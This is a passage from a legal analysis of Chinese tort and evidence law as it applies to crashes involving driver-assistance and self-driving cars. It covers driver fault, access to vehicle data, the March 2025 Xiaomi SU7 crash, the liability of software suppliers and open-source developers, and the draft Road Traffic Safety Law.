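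Article 1172 divides liability among people who harm somebody else. If the injured person is a driver who was also careless, the relevant rule is article 1173, which allows the court to reduce the wrongdoer's liability when the victim's own fault contributed to the harm. If the court put the driver's contribution to a 500,000 yuan loss at 60%, the carmaker would owe 200,000 yuan and the driver would bear the remaining 300,000. Whether liability is several or joint and several makes no difference here, because victims cannot recover the part of the loss attributed to their own fault from anyone else.

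One dispute is how careless the driver must be before a court reduces the award. Under the 2003 interpretation on personal injury, only gross negligence by the victim could reduce the damages if the defendant was liable without fault. The Supreme People's Court removed this rule too in 2020, and article 1173 simply refers to fault. A driver could still argue that a momentary glance at the speedometer should not reduce a claim against the maker of a defective car. The argument would hardly help a driver who was reading messages on a motorway, since most judges would probably call that gross negligence.

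A driver who used an accessory to defeat the monitoring system would face a much larger reduction. Article 1174 removes liability only if victims harmed themselves on purpose, and a driver who defeats the monitoring in order to sleep does not intend to crash. But if the monitoring would have woken the driver in time, the court could reduce the award to very little. A driver who relied on carmaker advertising that encouraged drivers to relax has a better case for a small reduction.

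A driver who has compensated a pedestrian may also claim against the carmaker. If the driver paid only the 480,000 yuan the court assigned them, they have nothing to recover. If the driver paid all 800,000 yuan because the pedestrian sued nobody else, they should be able to recover the carmaker's 320,000. But the driver would have to prove the defect, and a carmaker that took no part in the first lawsuit could contest every point decided there.

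Passengers are in a better position than drivers because they are usually blameless and can sue the driver and the carmaker together under the joint-claim clause. If the passenger was a friend travelling free in a private car, article 1217 of the Civil Code requires the court to reduce what the vehicle's side owes, unless the driver acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This rule exists because the driver was doing the passenger a favour, so it should not reduce the carmaker's share.

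## Obtaining and using the vehicle's data as evidence

Anyone who claims against a carmaker, whether a pedestrian, a passenger or the car's own driver, has to show what the driving system did in the seconds before the crash, but the carmaker usually holds the best record of that.

### What each side must prove

As in any product liability claim, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The carmaker must prove its defences and any driver fault that would reduce its share of liability. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law sets the standard of proof for ordinary civil facts at "high probability" (高度可能性). In software cases, the defect is often the hardest element to prove.

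Suppose a car with lane-keeping hits a cyclist at night. The cyclist does not know, and the driver may not know, whether the system was on, whether the camera detected the bicycle or which software version the car was running. An expert can inspect the camera but cannot tell from the wreck how the software classified what the camera saw. Sun Haoliang writes that in AI cases generally, companies hold the model parameters, training logs and operating records, and that strictly applying the ordinary rules of proof would leave victims with rights they cannot use.

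A car buyer, unlike the cyclist, can rely on article 23 of the Consumer Protection Law. If a consumer discovers a flaw in a motor vehicle within six months of receiving it, the business bears the burden of proof concerning the flaw. The rule helps only consumers, and a carmaker could argue that a "flaw" (瑕疵) in quality differs from a dangerous defect (缺陷).

### The data clause

The clause, which the state broadcaster's report follows closely, lists producers, sellers and operators "and other data controllers". An operator might be a robotaxi company that stores footage from its fleet. "Other data controllers" could also include a software supplier or a cloud company that holds the logs. Because the clause depends on control of the data, a court can require records from a company that is not liable to the victim.

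"True" (真实) means at least that the company may not alter the record. "Complete" (完整) is a stricter requirement. If a carmaker supplies the ten seconds in which the driver ignored an alarm but omits the minute in which the system twice lost the lane markings, its data are true but incomplete. A company should also disclose gaps in the log and supply the original data along with any summary its engineers write.

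The court can request only data within the "necessary scope" (必要范围). This should nearly always include data on speed, steering, braking, warnings and detected objects around the time of the crash, but usually not a month of the driver's journeys. A request for the whole system's source code is harder to justify than one for the log of a single trip, although a dispute about a design defect may require test results or reports of similar failures in other cars. The preamble to the Opinions, in the Supreme People's Court's announcement, lists the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law among their legal bases, so a carmaker can reasonably ask the court to blur bystanders' faces in the footage.

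The clause applies only to finding the cause of a road accident. A buyer who has had no accident but complains that a level 2 car was advertised as autonomous would have to rely on the general rules of evidence.

The word "may" (可以) gives the judge discretion, which makes sense when a car was stationary and nobody disputes the facts but is more troubling when the claimant has no other evidence. A claimant in that position should also rely on article 67 of the Civil Procedure Law, under which the court *must* investigate and collect evidence that a party cannot collect for objective reasons. The carmaker's exclusive control of a log is a good example of such a reason.

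### Collection, preservation and experts

Timing can decide the case because a company may delete old logs, a repair shop may scrap the car's computer, and a software update may change the system that an expert needs to test. Article 84 of the Civil Procedure Law lets a party ask the court to preserve evidence that could be lost or become hard to obtain. In an urgent case, the victim can apply before suing. A sensible application would cover the wreck, the recorder, the data on the carmaker's servers and a copy of the software version installed on the day of the crash.

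According to 姜, article 17 of the Opinions requires judges to guide the parties. For a cyclist without a lawyer, this could mean the judge points out that the claim needs the detection log as well as the police finding.

The same article directs courts to use three kinds of technical help. An appraiser (鉴定人) gives an independent expert opinion, for example on whether the brakes responded to the system's command. An expert assistant (专家辅助人) appears for one party and can challenge that opinion. A technical investigator (技术调查官) helps the judge understand the opinion and the challenge. Of the three, the expert assistant may matter most to a victim, because the few people who understand a particular driving system often work for the company that built it or for its suppliers. The Opinions do not solve the problem of cost, and an expert study of a software fault could easily cost more than a modest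 injury claim is worth.

Sun also describes separate checks for different kinds of technical evidence. For data stored on a blockchain, the court should examine whether the data were authentic before the upload and whether the platform is reliable. A carmaker can use a blockchain to show that nobody has changed a crash log since it was uploaded, but this does not show that the log was accurate when it was uploaded. For AI-generated evidence, the court considers how the prompts affected the result and whether repeated tests produce the same one. Both checks would apply to an AI reconstruction of a collision.

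### When a company withholds the data

According to Sun's summary of the rule, if a party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand them over, the court may infer that the other side's claim is true. The rule builds on article 95 of the Supreme People's Court's 2019 provisions on civil evidence. Under that article, if a party withholds evidence without good reason, the court may accept the opponent's assertion that the evidence is unfavourable to the party withholding it.

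The inference concerns what the data would have shown. Suppose the cyclist asserts that the system detected the bicycle four seconds before impact and gave no warning, and the carmaker refuses to produce the log. The court may accept that assertion, but it must still decide whether the failure to warn during those four seconds made the car unreasonably dangerous, and whether a warning would have prevented the collision. The cyclist therefore gains most by asserting something specific and plausible, because a general claim that the log would prove the case gives the judge little to accept.

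A company might have a good reason for producing no data. A fire may have destroyed the recorder before the car could transmit anything, or the car may never have stored the data requested. Trade secrets are a weaker excuse, because the 2019 provisions let the parties examine confidential documents without the public present. If a carmaker deletes the log after receiving a preservation order, the court can fine it under the Civil Procedure Law for destroying important evidence, in addition to drawing the inference against it.

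The inference has no effect on a company that is not a party to the lawsuit. If the cyclist sues only the driver, there is no claim against the carmaker for the court to decide, and it would be unfair to hold the carmaker's refusal against the driver. The court can fine an organisation that refuses to cooperate with its investigation, but a fine does not establish what the camera recorded. Victims therefore have a good reason to sue the carmaker together with the driver, even when the driver's insurance looks sufficient. They also have a reason to sue the producer as well as the dealer, because the dealer may have no access to the logs.

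Some scholars would go further. Ji Xuehong's proposal to shift more of the burden of proof to the better-informed party would, in its full form, reverse the burden, so that the carmaker has to prove that its system was sound. The difference shows when the carmaker cooperates fully and the facts remain unclear:

| What happens to the data | Inference from withholding | Reversed burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
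| The carmaker refuses to hand them over without good reason | The court may accept the victim's account of what they show | The carmaker loses unless it can prove the car was sound in another way |
| The carmaker hands over everything, but the cause stays unclear | The victim loses | The carmaker loses |
| The carmaker hands over data that show a sound system | The victim loses | The victim loses |

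The argument for reversal is strongest in the middle row. The carmaker chose the sensors and decided what to record, and under the present rule a company that records little has little to withhold. The carmaker also sold a system whose decisions even its engineers sometimes cannot explain. If somebody has to bear the cost of that uncertainty, the carmaker is better able to do so than a cyclist.

But a carmaker would then have to prove that its system was not to blame in every crash in which it was on, including many that careless drivers caused. The carmaker could have to pay for accidents nobody can explain, which is close to liability for every crash. Under a middle course, the victim would have to show that the system was active and that the car did something an attentive driver would not have done, and the carmaker would then have to explain the car's behavior. That seems fairer than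 either extreme, and judges can already come close to it by drawing reasonable conclusions from the known facts.

Fully reversing the burden of proof is a matter for the legislature. Article 1230 of the Civil Code does this for pollution by making the polluter prove that its conduct did not cause the harm, but neither the Code nor the Opinions do so for cars. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that in copyright cases the Opinions allow courts to require a developer that denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data and how its model operates. That duty to produce evidence does not settle who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

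### What the recorders store

A court can order a company to produce only data that exist. Several records may survive a crash, and their contents differ considerably.

| Record | Vehicles | Main content | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder, under national standard GB 39732-2020 | Passenger cars | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belt, and the sudden change of speed in the impact | Five seconds before the crash and a fraction of a second after |
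| Automated-driving recorder, under GB 44497-2024 | Level 3 and above | When the system switched on or off, requested a takeover or had a collision | Events as they occur |
| Data required by Shenzhen's regulation | Intelligent connected vehicles in Shenzhen | Position, driving mode, operating state, and video from inside and outside | At least 90 seconds before an accident or fault, kept for at least 30 days |
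| The carmaker's own logs | Connected cars | Whatever the company chooses to collect | The company's choice |

The event data recorder is a kind of black box designed mainly for studying impacts. It samples speed about twice a second, so a car travelling at 116 km/h covers about 16 metres between samples. If the car has the relevant equipment, the recorder also stores data such as the steering angle and emergency braking status.

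The recorder may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian, leaving the victim without data they need. It normally saves an event when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but a 1,800 kg car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the collision itself. Something else, such as an airbag deploying, would have to trigger the recorder.

The automated-driving recorder instead shows whether the human or the system was driving. Its standard took effect on 1 January 2026. The consultation draft, *智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统*, set requirements for two types of recorder, covering data elements, storage, reading, information security and crash resistance. The standard does not apply to level 2 cars, but the new driver-assistance standard should help with those from 2027, since its draft requirements included data recording.

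An appraiser can read the event data recorder through the car's diagnostic port, because the standard prescribes a common method. Only the carmaker can search its servers, and its engineers decide what the log contains and what each code means. An owner may try to obtain a copy of the log under article 45 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people access to their personal information, but the company may dispute that a steering command is personal information. An injured third party cannot use article 45 to obtain data from someone else's car.

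The company also has the best opportunity to alter its server data. The 2019 evidence provisions require judges to consider whether the computer system worked properly and whether the data was stored, transmitted and extracted reliably. The simplest check is to compare sources. If the server log shows the driver braking when the recorder in the wreck shows no braking, the carmaker needs to explain the discrepancy.

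### The crash of March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three college students in the car. Roadworks had closed the car's lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi gave data to the police and published a timeline on 1 April. The driver had been using navigation assistance, a level 2 function.

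| Time | What happened, according to Xiaomi | Legal question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver assistance was on, at 116 km/h | Was the system in use? |
| 22:28:17 | The car gave a mild distraction warning | Was the driver attentive? |
| 22:36:48 | The car warned the driver to hold the wheel | Was the driver attentive, and did the monitoring work? |
| 22:44:24 | The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down | Did the warning come in time? |
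| 22:44:25 | The driver took over, turned the wheel 22 degrees left and pressed the brake pedal to 31% | Who was in control, and was the reaction reasonable? |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel was 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal at 38% | Could harder braking have helped? |
| 22:44:26–28 | The car hit the barrier; the last speed confirmed before impact was about 97 km/h | Did the late warning cause the deaths or make the impact worse? |
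| 22:44:28 | The car triggered an emergency call | Did the rescue systems work? |

Both sides can use the timeline. The two early warnings suggest that the driver's attention had lapsed. But the second came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning, so it is weak evidence of what the driver was doing at 22:44. Xiaomi could argue that a driver watching the road would have noticed the roadworks without any alarm. The families could reply that the car approached a closed lane at 116 km/h and began to slow only a few seconds before the impact.

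The published timeline gives times in whole seconds and only a range for the collision, so the obstacle warning came roughly two to four seconds before impact. At the speeds Xiaomi reported, the car would have covered about 60 metres in two seconds and 120 in four. A driver who reacts within one second and then brakes hard needs just under 100 metres to stop from 116 km/h on a dry road. An alert driver might therefore have stopped with four seconds' warning, but nobody could have stopped with two, and steering would then have been the only way to avoid the barrier. A court would need the original log, with fractions of a second, so "complete" data has to mean more than a published summary.

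The event data recorder could not replace that log. Its five seconds of data would probably include the driver's braking and steering, but not the warnings at 22:28 and 22:36. It also would not show when the camera first captured the barriers or whether the software recognised them.

Even the full log would not settle whether the car was defective. Xiaomi said that the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. The log might confirm that the function worked as designed, but the court would still have to judge the design and the accompanying warnings. It would need other evidence to do that, including the manual, the advertising, and tests of how soon comparable cars detect roadworks.

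### Disengagement just before impact

刘's article says only that the Opinions *may* (或) end the practice of shifting the blame to the driver at the last moment, although its headline declares that the practice is now history. The March 2025 crash suggests that the article's more cautious wording is right.

The first thing to establish is whether the driver or the software switched the system off. In many cars, the driver's braking or steering cancels the assistance, which is sensible because the driver and the system should not issue conflicting commands. According to Xiaomi, this driver took control one second after the warning. A log showing only that the system was off at impact would look the same if the software had switched itself off. The court needs the entry that records the reason, and the data clause gives it a clear basis to ask for one.

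The Opinions weaken the carmaker's simplest argument, that the driver is responsible because the system was off at the time of the crash. A defect at 22:44:20 can cause a collision at 22:44:27, even if the driver takes the wheel in between. The Opinions now expressly invite judges to obtain the vehicle's data, so a carmaker that relies on the moment of disengagement can expect questions about the seconds before it.

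Drivers will still often be blamed, since the Opinions leave both their duty to watch the road and the victim's burden of proof unchanged. The Opinions also contain no rule that treats the system as in use during a crash if it was on shortly before. The American road safety regulator has a similar rule, but only for reporting. Companies must report certain crashes if driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A similar presumption in Chinese civil cases would stop arguments about whether the system was on in the final second, although it would not prove that the system was defective.

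## Liability of software and component suppliers

Carmakers often buy their driving systems from other companies, but the vehicle article's compensation clauses, as 安 reproduces them, name only drivers, producers and sellers. The data clause can apply to a software supplier, but only with respect to its records.

Other parts of the Opinions distinguish between developers, providers and users. In copyright disputes, courts are to weigh the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role and who profited. Xiao Yudan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls this a layered system of liability along the industry chain (安, 2026, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*). The vehicle article has no such layers, probably because it takes its terms from product liability law, which has no separate category for developers.

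In March 2021 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft traffic law under which the authorities would determine the liability of both the driver and the automated driving system's developer. According to Zhong Lun, the amendment that took effect the following month left this provision out. 刘 reports that the 2026 draft makes carmakers and importers responsible for traffic violations committed in automated mode. That rule does not mention developers either.

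Most victims lose little from the gap, because the carmaker is liable for a defect in the car no matter who made the faulty part. The supplier's liability matters to a victim if the carmaker is bankrupt, but more often it matters to a carmaker that has paid the victim and wants to recover the money from the supplier.

### Suing the supplier as a producer

Article 1202 of the Civil Code makes "the producer" of a defective product liable, without limiting this to finished products. Similarly, the Product Quality Law excludes buildings but covers the materials and fittings that go into them, so a part remains a product when built into something larger. A camera unit that a supplier makes and sells to a carmaker should therefore count as a product, and the supplier as its producer.

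A supplier's brand may strengthen the claim against it. Under a 2002 reply from the Supreme People's Court, later updated for the Civil Code, any company that presents itself as a product's maker by putting its name or trademark on the product counts as a producer. Some suppliers' names appear on the car's screen or bodywork, but a badge advertising the driving system presents the supplier as the maker of that system, and probably not of the whole car.

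A claim against a supplier is harder to prove than one against the carmaker, because the victim must trace the danger to a particular part. Suppose one company made the camera, another wrote the perception software that identifies objects in the camera's images, and the carmaker wrote the program that decides when to brake. If the car hits a cyclist, the camera may have produced a dark image, the perception software may have misclassified the cyclist as a shadow, or the braking program may have treated a correct detection as a false alarm. Each company can blame the other two, and a supplier can also argue that its part was sound on delivery and that the carmaker installed it badly.

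A victim with a solvent carmaker to sue therefore has little reason to start with the supplier.

### Whether driving software is a product

A control unit with preinstalled software is clearly a product, but a supplier may deliver only code, which the carmaker loads into its own hardware. Once in the car, that code has the physical form that Sun Haoliang associates with product liability. However, the supplier did not sell the car, so it could argue that it only licensed information.

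Scholars have proposed ways around this argument. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a law journal article on reforming product liability for AI, rejects tangibility as the test and would separate products from services type by type. Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng of Zhengzhou University also treat AI as a product. In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (2020), they call for a future law to make designers liable without fault and would reverse the burden of proof for design defects. They wrote under the old Tort Liability Law, but the Civil Code kept its basic rule on producers. If a new law is needed to add designers, current law presumably does not clearly cover a company that only designs.

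It would nevertheless be odd if a supplier's liability depended on whether it shipped its code on a circuit board or sent it over a network. The code steers the same car in both cases, and a pedestrian faces the same danger. A better test is what the supplier's work does in the car:

| What the supplier provides | More convincing classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A control unit with driving software installed | Product | It is a manufactured part |
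| Code that the carmaker installs | Product, though open to dispute | It does the same work as the installed software |
| A monthly subscription to navigation assistance | Product | The method of payment does not change what steers the car |
| Live map or traffic data | Unclear | It is information, but the car may act on it without asking the driver |
| An engineer's visit to calibrate the cameras | Service | The dispute concerns how carefully a person worked |

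An update to the driving software should be treated as a product, like the code it replaces, although the update complicates the producer's defences. Otherwise a company could sell a basic system as a product and then turn most of it into a "service" by sending new versions.

None of this affects a claim against the carmaker, which sold the car as a whole.

### The Hangzhou ruling

A software supplier that wants to be judged by fault will probably cite the Hangzhou Internet Court's decision on generative AI. A user asked an app about a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the app repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued and lost. The judgment is final because neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

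The court held that the offer did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as its provider's agent. The same reasoning would apply to a car's voice assistant that promised to pay for any crash. But if the assistant told a driver that it was safe to sleep, a victim could use a recording of the statement as evidence that the car's warnings were inadequate.

The more important holding for suppliers is that generative AI is a service, so a wrong answer alone does not make the provider liable. The court's reasons for this fit driving software badly, and driving software also causes harm differently. The app's user could check the answer against the university's website before relying on it, whereas a steering command moves the car as soon as the software issues it, and a pedestrian in front has no chance to check it.

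This distinction will be harder to draw inside a modern car. Suppose a voice assistant built on a large language model answers questions about restaurants and also controls the lights. If it invents a restaurant, the case resembles the one in Hangzhou. If it misunderstands a request to dim the reading lamp and turns off the headlights on a dark road, the car itself has failed. Courts should look at what the output did, not at whether the supplier calls its model generative. Otherwise a supplier could escape product liability by using a generative model to steer the car.

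### Suing the supplier for fault

A victim who cannot show that the software is a product can still sue the supplier for negligence under article 1165 of the Civil Code. The supplier's precautions would probably matter most among the factors in article 3 of the Opinions. The victim might show that the supplier never tested its software on unlit roads, or that another carmaker had reported the same failure and the supplier did nothing.

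Even if the software counts as a service, its supplier would owe a higher standard of care than a chatbot provider. Sun writes that the Opinions keep fault as the basis of liability even for high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, but expect more care from the provider. Software that steers a car at motorway speed should presumably be treated similarly. Liang also concludes from recent Chinese cases that courts expect more of a provider that controls its system and earns money from it. Both are true of a supplier that sells its software for each car and keeps updating it.

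The Opinions' basic principles, as described in the court's announcement, support the same approach. Under them, judges should consider how general and specialised models, and open and closed ones, differ in how they work, how their risks spread and how far anyone can control them. The supplier of a closed model built only for driving has a great deal of control, while the developer of a general image model that a carmaker adapts for its own cars has much less and may not know about the use.

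The victim will have difficulty proving carelessness because the supplier holds the test reports, error logs and internal messages that would prove it. Even if the court obtains this evidence, it may show that the supplier was careful and the software failed anyway, in which case the victim loses the claim for fault. The supplier may also prove that it told the carmaker not to use the system at night, which would shift the blame back to the carmaker.

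### Free open-source code

The Opinions give one group of software developers special relief. Open-source code is code that its authors publish for others to use and change. You Yunting (2026), a lawyer, quotes the provision in *最高院出台新规：开源AI软件如何做风险披露才能真正免责？*. Its general rule tells courts to weigh the type of licence, the limits on rights, safety measures and disclosure, and to grant appropriate relief. A more specific rule allows a court to find the developer or provider not liable if:

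- it supplied some of the code modules needed to develop AI software;
- it supplied them free of charge as open source;
- it publicly explained their functions and safety risks; and
- the harm came from someone else's use of the code.

According to the drafters' commentary, as reported by 安, people who give code away should owe a lower duty of care because they earn nothing from licensing it and usually cannot control how others use it. Shen Weixing gave 央视新闻 much the same reasons. Zhao Jingwu, who teaches law at Beihang University, says in 孙满桃 (2026), *开源创新能有多大容错空间？*, that courts should use the listed factors to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. He also says the developer is not liable in cases of disclosure, which slightly overstates the rule, because it provides only that the court "may" (可以) reach that result.

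You doubts that many developers qualify yet. He checked the licences of four well-known Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found disclaimers of liability but no explanation of the models' functions or risks. He suggests that developers state what the software is for, where it should not be used and which limitations they know about. That is good advice, but the rule does not require the explanation to be in the licence. A technical report published with the model might be enough.

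It is doubtful whether the relief extends to car crashes. The provision is in the part of the Opinions on intellectual property, and it most obviously applies when someone builds a program from free code and infringes a copyright. But the Chinese word for the harm (侵权) covers wrongful injury as well as infringement, and a duty to disclose *safety* risks would be strange if the provision covered only copyright. The commentary's reasons also apply to injuries.

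Suppose a programmer publishes a free lane-detection module and warns that it fails in snow. A carmaker builds it into a car, which leaves the road in a snowstorm. Even without the special rule, the programmer has a good case for relief from liability, because the Product Quality Law covers goods made *for sale* and a careful warning is strong evidence against negligence. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* also considers a separate open-source defence unnecessary. Relief for the programmer would not help the carmaker, which chose the module and sold the car, and would leave it with nobody to recover from.

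Commercial driving software will rarely qualify for the relief from liability for software supplied free of charge, because a supplier that charges carmakers for a system has not supplied it free, even if it contains free modules. Baidu's case is less simple, because it has published code from its Apollo driving platform since 2017 and also runs a business based on the technology. A court could reasonably grant relief for a module that a third party downloaded but refuse it for a system that Baidu sold and maintained. If the software is a defective product, the Opinions cannot remove the no-fault liability that the Civil Code imposes.

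### Recovering the money from the supplier

The Civil Code has no article specifically on recourse between a carmaker and a component supplier. Article 1203 covers recourse between the producer and the seller. Article 1204 allows a producer that has paid compensation to recover from a third party, such as a carrier or a warehouse, whose fault caused the defect. A supplier could count as such a third party, but the carmaker would then have to prove the supplier's fault, even though the carmaker was itself liable without fault. The carmaker could instead argue that the supplier is also a producer and should ultimately bear the loss from its own defect, just as a producer does when a seller has paid. That seems fairer, but the Code's wording does not clearly provide for it.

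The supply contract is usually the better basis. The carmaker has to prove that the system fell short of what the supplier promised and that this caused the loss, and it generally does not have to prove carelessness. Three problems can still defeat or reduce its claim:

1. The contract may not have promised enough. A supplier that agreed to detect pedestrians in daylight has not broken its promise if the software misses one at night.
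2. The carmaker may be too late. Under article 621 of the Civil Code, a buyer that reports no fault within two years of delivery must normally accept that the goods were as agreed, unless a warranty period applies or the supplier knew or should have known of the fault. A crash victim can generally sue for up to ten years after the first buyer received the product.
3. The contract may limit what the supplier pays. Article 506 makes such a clause invalid for injury to the other party, and for property loss that the supplier caused on purpose or through gross negligence. The injured pedestrian is not a party to the contract and the carmaker has lost only money, so the limit will probably hold if the supplier was merely careless.

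These limits bind the carmaker but not the victim, who never signed the contract.

### A perception fault in a bought-in system

Carmakers and suppliers rarely publish their contracts, so the terms in this example are invented. In the earlier crash, the carmaker had to pay a pedestrian 320,000 yuan. A supplier had provided the perception software and promised that it would detect pedestrians on unlit roads from 80 metres away. The pedestrian was wearing dark clothes, and the car did not brake.

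Before claiming against a supplier, the carmaker has to find out where the failure occurred. After a crash with a pedestrian, for example, its engineers can run the stored camera images through the version of the supplier's software that was in the car. If the images show the pedestrian clearly at 80 metres and the software doesn't detect anyone, the fault is the supplier's. If the software detects the pedestrian but the carmaker's own program doesn't respond, the carmaker has no claim against the supplier. If the images are too dark to use, the dispute is then about the camera or its installation.

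Suppose the test points to the supplier. How much the carmaker recovers then depends on the contract and on its own conduct:

| What the court finds | The carmaker recovers |
|---|---|
| The supplier broke its promise, and the contract sets no limit | 320,000 yuan |
| The same, but the carmaker's poor calibration caused 30% of the loss | 224,000 yuan |
| The supplier was careless, and the contract limits its liability to 50,000 yuan per accident | 50,000 yuan |
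| The same limit applies, but the supplier had hidden a known fault | 320,000 yuan |

In the last two rows, the carmaker has a strong reason to look for evidence of what the supplier knew. Complaints from other carmakers would be especially useful, but the supplier holds them, and a carmaker without a contractual right to see such records will need the court's help.

The carmaker wants to argue in the pedestrian's case that the car was sound, but to recover from the supplier it has to argue that the perception software was defective. The supplier will then cite the carmaker's earlier statements against it. If the supplier took no part in the first case, it can also dispute the finding of a defect and argue that the carmaker defended itself badly or settled for too much.

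The carmaker can reduce this risk by asking the court to bring the supplier into the pedestrian's lawsuit. Article 59 of the Civil Procedure Law allows a court to notify a third party with a legal interest in the outcome. The supplier could then examine the evidence and challenge the expert before the court decides whether the car was defective. However, adding the supplier can make a simple claim much slower for the pedestrian if the two companies dispute evidence such as a camera image.

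## Accidents while the vehicle is driving itself

The joint-claim clause leaves out automated driving, probably because, as Zhang Li told 安, the system has taken the driver's place. This reason fits a robotaxi better than a level 3 car, where the person in the driver's seat must still take over when the system signals.

For accidents while the vehicle is driving itself, the Opinions have no clause expressly telling courts to accept a combined claim against the operator and the carmaker. A victim can still bring one, because article 1172 of the Civil Code does not depend on the Opinions. Suppose a robotaxi company leaves a camera dirty and the driving software also has a defect. The victim can claim against the company for its carelessness and against the carmaker for the defect, and the court can divide the damages under article 1172.

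The rest of the vehicle article covers automated driving, so the court settles traffic liability first and then looks for a product defect. The first step is hard to apply because traffic law assumes that a person is driving. When two motor vehicles collide, article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law makes the party at fault pay, but software cannot be negligent. If a hidden software error made a robotaxi swerve into another car, the company could argue that it was not at fault and owes nothing beyond the compulsory insurance.

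A court can avoid that result by first judging the vehicle's driving as if a person had done it, and considering why it drove badly only at the second step. The police in Qingdao seem to have done much the same in June 2026, after a driverless delivery van ran into the back of a Tesla waiting at a red light. *应对自动驾驶，保险制度如何跟上* (孟, 2026) reported that the police found the van's operator fully responsible.

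### Who takes the driver's place

When an ordinary car crashes, its user pays the compensation. A 2001 reply from the Supreme People's Court offers a way to identify the user when nobody is steering. The court held that a registered owner who had sold a car without changing the registration was not liable, because they no longer controlled the car's operation or profited from it.

On that test, a robotaxi company is the obvious candidate. It decides where its cars run, maintains them, can usually stop them remotely, and collects the fares. A passenger chooses the destination, but passengers in ordinary taxis do too, and they are not liable for the driver's mistakes. If the company employs a safety operator to sit in the car or watch it remotely, article 1191 of the Civil Code makes the company liable to the victim for that employee's mistakes at work.

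Liability is harder to assign when a privately owned level 3 car is driving itself. The person in the driver's seat switched the system on and benefits from the trip, but the law allowed them to hand over control. Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told the China Youth Daily that it is not very appropriate to hold the driver responsible when the system was driving, and that rules built on the driver's fault need adjusting (刘言, 2026, *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*). For now, though, no national statute makes the carmaker liable for compensation in the driver's place, so a victim will probably still sue the person in the seat, or the owner, as the party on the vehicle's side.

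Zhang Li suggests that people in the car may have a duty to supervise it, separate from any duty to drive, but such a duty needs limits. A broad duty would defeat the purpose of level 3, because a driver who must watch the road all the time is in effect using driver assistance. It makes even less sense for a robotaxi passenger, who may be asleep, drunk or a child and has no controls to use. A narrower duty for level 3 drivers to stay awake, respond to takeover requests and not interfere with the monitoring system is easier to defend. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel or opens a door into a cyclist is at fault under ordinary rules, without any duty to supervise.

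### Which autonomous vehicles may use public roads

On 15 December 2025, the industry ministry permitted the first two level 3 models to operate in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing, according to *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (武, 2026). One model is for congested city roads and the other is for expressways. The Changan Deepal in Chongqing may drive itself at up to 50 km/h, and the BAIC Arcfox in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

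These cars run under a national pilot scheme that four ministries set up in November 2023. According to *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, by 段 and colleagues (2023) at the law firm Han Kun, a carmaker must apply together with an operating company, which may be a robotaxi firm or a ride-hailing platform. The operating company must put a trained safety operator in the driver's seat and confine automated driving to the permitted roads, for example with an electronic fence. Even while the system is driving, the safety operator must watch the vehicle and its surroundings, and take over on request or whenever conditions become unsuitable. That is much stricter than the general definition of level 3, which lets a driver look away.

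Robotaxis with no one in the driver's seat depend mainly on local permission. Wuhan's rules allow approved companies to run commercial services with no safety operator in the car. In Shenzhen, an intelligent connected vehicle may use the special economic zone's roads once it has a registration certificate, plates and a licence, but Zhong Lun notes that fully autonomous vehicles without a driver may use only the areas and roads that the traffic police designate. The consultation draft of Beijing's December 2024 regulation, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, covered vehicles at level 3 and above and limited them to areas and roads that the city government chooses.

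A mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, will set a common safety threshold for level 3 and level 4 systems from 1 July 2027. The authorities published the final version in August 2026. Yicai reported that it has an appendix on the safety file. This file normally contains the carmaker's evidence that its system is safe enough, so it could be valuable in a dispute about a design defect.

Cui Dongshu, who heads China's passenger car association, said the mandatory standards require carmakers to tell users the system's limits. He said they also make the driver fully responsible at level 2 and the carmaker responsible for the system's safety at level 3. That division of responsibility accurately describes who must make the system safe, but it doesn't decide who compensates a victim, because a technical standard cannot override the Civil Code.

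Until the standard takes effect in July 2027, cars in the pilot scheme must meet the scheme's conditions. The system must continuously recognise its design operating conditions and activate only within them. It also needs a safe way to hand over control, a strategy for minimising risk if nobody takes over, and a recorder. A car that lacks one of these functions would be hard to defend as reasonably safe, even before then.

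### The draft traffic law

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give autonomous vehicles a national legal basis for the first time. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025) had argued in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that it was too early for national legislation and that local rules should come first.

The legislature gave the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law its first reading on 25 August 2026 and published it on 28 August for 30 days of public comment (任, 2026, *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定*). No later steps had been confirmed as of December 2026. Bills usually go through three readings before a vote, and the draft leaves its effective date blank, so a court deciding a case now cannot apply its new chapter as law.

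The chapter, articles 95 to 103, turns on whether the automated-driving function is active. If it is not, the ordinary rules apply, as they do to every car that has only driver assistance. If it is active, the main provisions are these:

| Article | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| 96 | The carmaker or importer must ensure that the function cannot be activated outside its design operating conditions, and nobody may alter the function without authorisation |
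| 97 | The carmaker or importer answers for traffic violations |
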